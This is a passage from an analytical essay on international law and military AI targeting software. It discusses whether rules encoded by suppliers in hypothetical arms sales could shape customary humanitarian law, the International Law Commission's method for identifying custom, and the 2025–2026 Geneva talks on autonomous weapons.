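Norland's first objection is about sovereignty, since it answers for its own attacks and its voters did not elect Estmark's ministers. This objection would be strong if Estmark hid the limit, but it is much weaker if Estmark discloses rule set A and Norland agrees to it in the contract. Its consent gives Estmark's reading of the law an authority that Estmark could not claim alone. Norland has also accepted a restricted product and can still plan the strike without the system.

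The seller's reading of the law may also be looser than the buyer's. If Norland sold Estmark a system with rule set B, the software could help plan attacks that Estmark's own law forbids. A buyer should therefore be free to tighten the rules it receives, even if it cannot loosen them.

Norland's dependence on Estmark in wartime is a more serious problem. Suppose Estmark's new government adopts a different reading of humanitarian law and sends it to Norland's systems in the middle of a battle. Norland agreed only to the old rules, so the contract should fix the edition of the rules and require Norland's consent to any change. Norland would also want the system to keep working if the connection to Estmark failed, but Estmark would then be unable to switch it off.

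A buyer can also turn to a supplier with looser conditions. While Washington restricted exports of armed drones, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese ones. If Estmark loses the sale, it avoids complicity but loses its influence, and Norland may end up with a system that has no legal limits. This risk is greater for planning software, which an army might build from a freely available model, than for a product like the F-35, which few countries can replace. It also depends on the limit, since Norland has little reason to change suppliers over a rule against killing prisoners, which it says it already follows, but might do so over a rule that excludes every revenue target.

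To check whether Norland was entering false facts, Estmark would need records of the attacks Norland planned. Norland would be reluctant to give a foreign government its target files, just as Israel limited what it told Britain. Estmark might not want them either, because files that revealed unlawful attacks could give it the knowledge that triggers Article 6 and force it to refuse the next sale.

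## Whether encoded rules would change customary law

Suppose Estmark sells rule set A, which ignores an object's revenue, to twenty armies, and for ten years none of them bombs an export terminal just to cut off its owner's income. A lawyer might then argue that customary law has come to forbid such attacks. If Norland had instead sold them rule set B, which counts revenue, another lawyer could argue that custom now permits them. If either argument were accepted, an engineering choice would become law for states that never bought the software.

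### How practice becomes law

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out the usual method for identifying custom in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The conclusions do not bind states. But the United States called the text "an impressive draft", according to a Commission meeting record, so the method has some standing even with the government whose targeting law is most disputed.

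A rule of customary law requires both a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Neither is enough alone, so a lawyer must find separate evidence for each.

States already accept that they may attack only military objectives, so encoded rules would mainly affect what counts as one. If Norland bombs the oil terminal in the variant case, which doesn't supply the army, and defends the strike by calling the terminal a military objective, it accepts the rule but argues for a looser interpretation of it.

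Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty must also take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what it means. For Additional Protocol I, that would require a common understanding among about 175 states, although a party's silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction. American strikes cannot establish such an agreement, because the United States is not a party. Practice by only some of the parties is a weaker aid to interpretation.

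### Whether code is an act or a plan

Encoded rules become the conduct of a state when its defence ministry installs the code and orders its forces to use it, not while the code is still on a supplier's test server. The International Law Commission counts both verbal and physical acts as state practice, including executive orders, official statements and the deployment of weapons. An encoded rule resembles a military manual until it is applied to real targets. If it has stopped forty planned attacks during a war, it is much closer to operational conduct.

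A military AI system's refusals are harder to count as state practice than its attacks, because inaction counts only if the state deliberately abstains. Estmark abstains deliberately when its lawyers choose rule set A, since they know which attacks it will stop. But if a targeting program has learned from old files to leave export terminals off its lists, and nobody has noticed, the government has not deliberately abstained from attacking them.

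The Commission says that practice against a state's clear interests is more likely to reflect acceptance as law. If Estmark passed up a strike that might have stopped an enemy offensive, its restraint would be better evidence of such acceptance than a refusal during an exercise.

### Secret settings

A practice can contribute to customary law only if other states know about it, though it need not be public. A classified setting in a military AI system therefore cannot contribute until other governments learn of it. Sharing the setting with allies would inform them, but not the oil exporters whose terminals it puts at risk.

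Those exporters would see the strikes, but they could not tell from the wreckage whether the attacker had justified them as cutting off the army's fuel or as cutting off tax revenue. British and French strikes on Islamic State's oil left the same uncertainty.

Secrecy also weakens any argument from silence. A government's failure to protest can help to show that it accepts a practice as law, but only if it was in a position to react, and it cannot react to code it does not know about. If Norland kept rule set B secret for ten years, it could not then cite the lack of objections as evidence that other governments accepted the rules as law.

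### Limits that a state calls policy

A state accepts a practice as law when it acts from a sense of legal right or obligation. If Estmark labels its ban on attacking revenue targets "government policy", a thousand refusals by its AI system will show that the ban worked, but not that Estmark thought the law required it. Labelling the ban "Article 52, as Estmark interprets it" would provide evidence of that belief, provided other states could see the label.

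Governments often describe restraint as policy so they can abandon it freely, but they describe permission to attack as law because they need to justify the attack. If military AI systems recorded both descriptions faithfully, the permissions would be better evidence of custom than the restraints, even if the systems refused far more attacks than they allowed. Over time, this could favour looser readings of humanitarian law.

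Contradictory positions can reduce a state's influence on customary law. The International Law Commission recommends assessing all of a state's available practice together, and giving it less weight if it varies. It cites a case in which Italy relied on a Greek Supreme Court decision about state immunity. The International Court of Justice found that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument, because the Greek government had refused to enforce the decision and later Greek rulings had reached the opposite conclusion.

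The same method would count against the Office of Legal Counsel's sentence about civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities", because it conflicts with the Defense Department's manual and practice. Code based on that sentence would add another inconsistency to the American record. The executive's view usually carries particular weight abroad, but here two parts of the executive disagree.

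A state can also stay outside an emerging rule by objecting while the rule is forming and continuing to object. The objection must be clear and known to other states, so an American system that secretly applied rule set B would not preserve an American objection to a ban on attacking revenue targets. The published *Law of War Manual* would preserve it better.

### Suppliers' defaults and copied models

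The conduct of companies does not itself create or express custom. The Commission treats it as relevant only when states endorse it or react to it. If a supplier's model happens to refuse attacks on export terminals, the refusal does not express any state's legal opinion. It becomes relevant if a ministry tests the model, notices how it treats targets that generate revenue, and keeps that behaviour because the ministry considers it legally correct.

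Buying a model is weak evidence that a state has decided to adopt the model's reading of the law. A ministry may have chosen it for its speed or price without asking about Article 52. A government's dispute with a supplier may also show little. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was an act of state, but it did not concern targeting law.

If many armies used the same model, their states could appear to agree on the law. The International Law Commission requires practice to be widespread, representative and consistent, and copies of one model may behave very consistently. The Commission sets no minimum duration, so an update could in principle spread a uniform practice within weeks.

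A state's practice can count toward customary law even if it copied the rule from another state. Governments have long borrowed from one another's military manuals, and a state that examines a borrowed rule before adopting it has made its own decision. But if twenty armies accept the same default without examining it, they have not each reached a legal conclusion. A lawyer should therefore count the governments that knew about the rule and accepted it as law, rather than the number of systems installed.

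The Commission also looks for the participation of "specially affected" states, those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For foreign investment, these include the countries that send capital and those that receive it. For attacks on sources of revenue, they should include oil exporters as well as countries with large air forces, so a rule encoded only by the states that carry out such attacks would not be representative.

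### What states accept as evidence

The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law tested this method on humanitarian law. Its researchers spent about ten years collecting manuals, legislation, court decisions, official statements and reports of military operations.

In November 2006 the United States replied through John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel. They did not deny that customary humanitarian law exists, but they objected to how the study had found it. They thought it:

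- relied too much on manuals and other written material compared with what forces did in operations;
- gave too much weight to statements by the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations;
- paid too little attention to states with the most experience of armed conflict;
- inferred legal belief from manuals that states may have written for reasons of policy.

They illustrated these objections with four rules, none of which was the definition of a military objective. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, one of the study's editors, replied in 2007 and defended its use of manuals, which contain a state's instructions to its own forces.

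Encoded rules would partly answer the American objection to written material, because a system's logs can show that it applied an instruction to real targets, not just that a government gave the instruction to its officers in a manual. Encoded rules would not answer the objection about policy and might strengthen it, since software often combines legal limits with political ones.

The American standard also weakens the case for the American reading, because if manuals are weak evidence, so are the US manual's passages on war-sustaining objects. The US strikes on Taliban drug laboratories are better evidence because they were actual attacks on a source of revenue. But they are still the practice of one state, and a customary rule requires the practice of many states.

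The Commission later agreed with part of the American criticism. It says the Red Cross's statements are not practice, though they may shape how states behave, and the organization's publications may help identify practice. It also requires separate evidence of legal belief. But it rejects the idea that "specially affected" refers to a state's relative power.

### Change that nobody debates

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that weapons practice can change norms without open debate. In a 2018 article and a 2022 book, they challenged the assumption that governments first agree on a norm in public and then apply it. On their account, designing, testing and using weapons also creates norms, because people come to see what they routinely do as appropriate.

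Bode and Huelss's main example is air defence. Over several decades, armed forces automated more of the work of detecting, tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles. Some operators now have only seconds to accept or stop an engagement. They argue that this reduced role came to count as adequate human control although governments had never openly decided that it should.

A norm in their sense is a shared understanding of appropriate conduct, which is broader than a legal rule, so a lawyer can accept their account of air defence and still deny that custom changed. But ordinary practice can influence some standards in targeting law. A court deciding what precautions were "feasible", or what a reasonable commander would have done, may look at what commanders usually do. If most armies come to check a proposed target for 20 seconds, a longer check may start to look unreasonable, even if no government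 has announced a new reading of Article 57.

This explanation works less well for revenue targets. Whether a terminal "contributes effectively to military action" does not depend on what commanders usually do, so repeated strikes could change the law only through custom or agreement among the treaty's parties.

Air defence is also an unusually easy case. The Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2026) says that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always under human supervision. Habits formed in those conditions may not carry over to an oil terminal with people working on it. Familiar practice can also provoke a ban rather than acceptance, as it did with anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades. The Red Cross still shares part of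 Bode and Huelss's concern, and warns that without clear limits, future practice could erode existing protections.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. They decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

The talks have concentrated on human control. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, such as limits on an operation's area and duration. It also required compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions, but defined none of them. One clause required states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects" but did not settle whether the revenue an object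 generates can make it military.

The revised text that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that, read literally, this could cover separate sensors and software that are merely able to contribute to an attack, and might make them subject to weapons reviews. That could matter for a program that sends targets to an autonomous weapon, but it would give reviewers no guidance on which reading of Article 52 the program should apply.

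Governments were still far apart at a preparatory meeting that month, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been cut. It wanted legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

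Turkey stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", according to another United Nations transcript. Such statements are evidence of what states accept as law, and this one makes it hard to cite Turkey's support for the report as acceptance of a new duty.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and left open whether it would be binding.

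*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a campaigner's account of the drafting. Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the final text. Delegates had also argued over whether the instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

Whether a provision restates existing custom or creates a new rule affects which states it would bind. If states agreed that it restated custom, lawyers could cite it against countries that never joined the instrument. A new treaty rule would bind only its parties, unless it later became custom. Supporters of a ban could start negotiations outside the Convention, as some observers suggest, but Russia and the United States could then stay out.

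So far, neither the drafts nor the November decision addresses the dispute over revenue. An agreement on human control alone would not settle it, and neither do the allies' own policies on human judgement.

### The Red Cross's proposal and a planned manual

The Red Cross's position paper, first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, covers targeting rules in more detail. It says that commanders must assess in advance whether every strike an autonomous weapon might make while active would be lawful. It adds that such a weapon cannot easily judge whether an object has become a military objective through its use or purpose, because that depends on context that a general target profile may miss.

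The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons may attack. In 2021 it suggested limiting those targets to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. An oil terminal is not military by nature, so under that limit an autonomous weapon could attack neither the original terminal nor the variant, whichever reading was right. The ban on targeting people would also stop a state from targeting the night workers with an autonomous weapon.

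These proposals would keep autonomous weapons out of the dispute over revenue but would not resolve it. They would not affect a planner who used a language model to draft the same attack, because the paper excludes software that supports human decisions.

Another route is the manual on AI in warfare planned by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. Earlier expert manuals on cyber and space operations included positions on war-sustaining objects, so this one could also address that dispute. It would be most useful to engineers if it set out the competing readings and named the governments that hold each. Like the earlier manuals, it could not bind states, but governments could publicly endorse or reject its rules, and those reactions would be evidence of custom.

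A government can publish its reading of the law without waiting for a treaty or a manual. When states joined the Protocol, many published their understanding of "feasible" and "military advantage". Estmark could likewise publish the one line, on revenue, in which its rule set differs from Norland's, and state that it regards that line as law. Other governments could then object without Estmark having revealed any targets.
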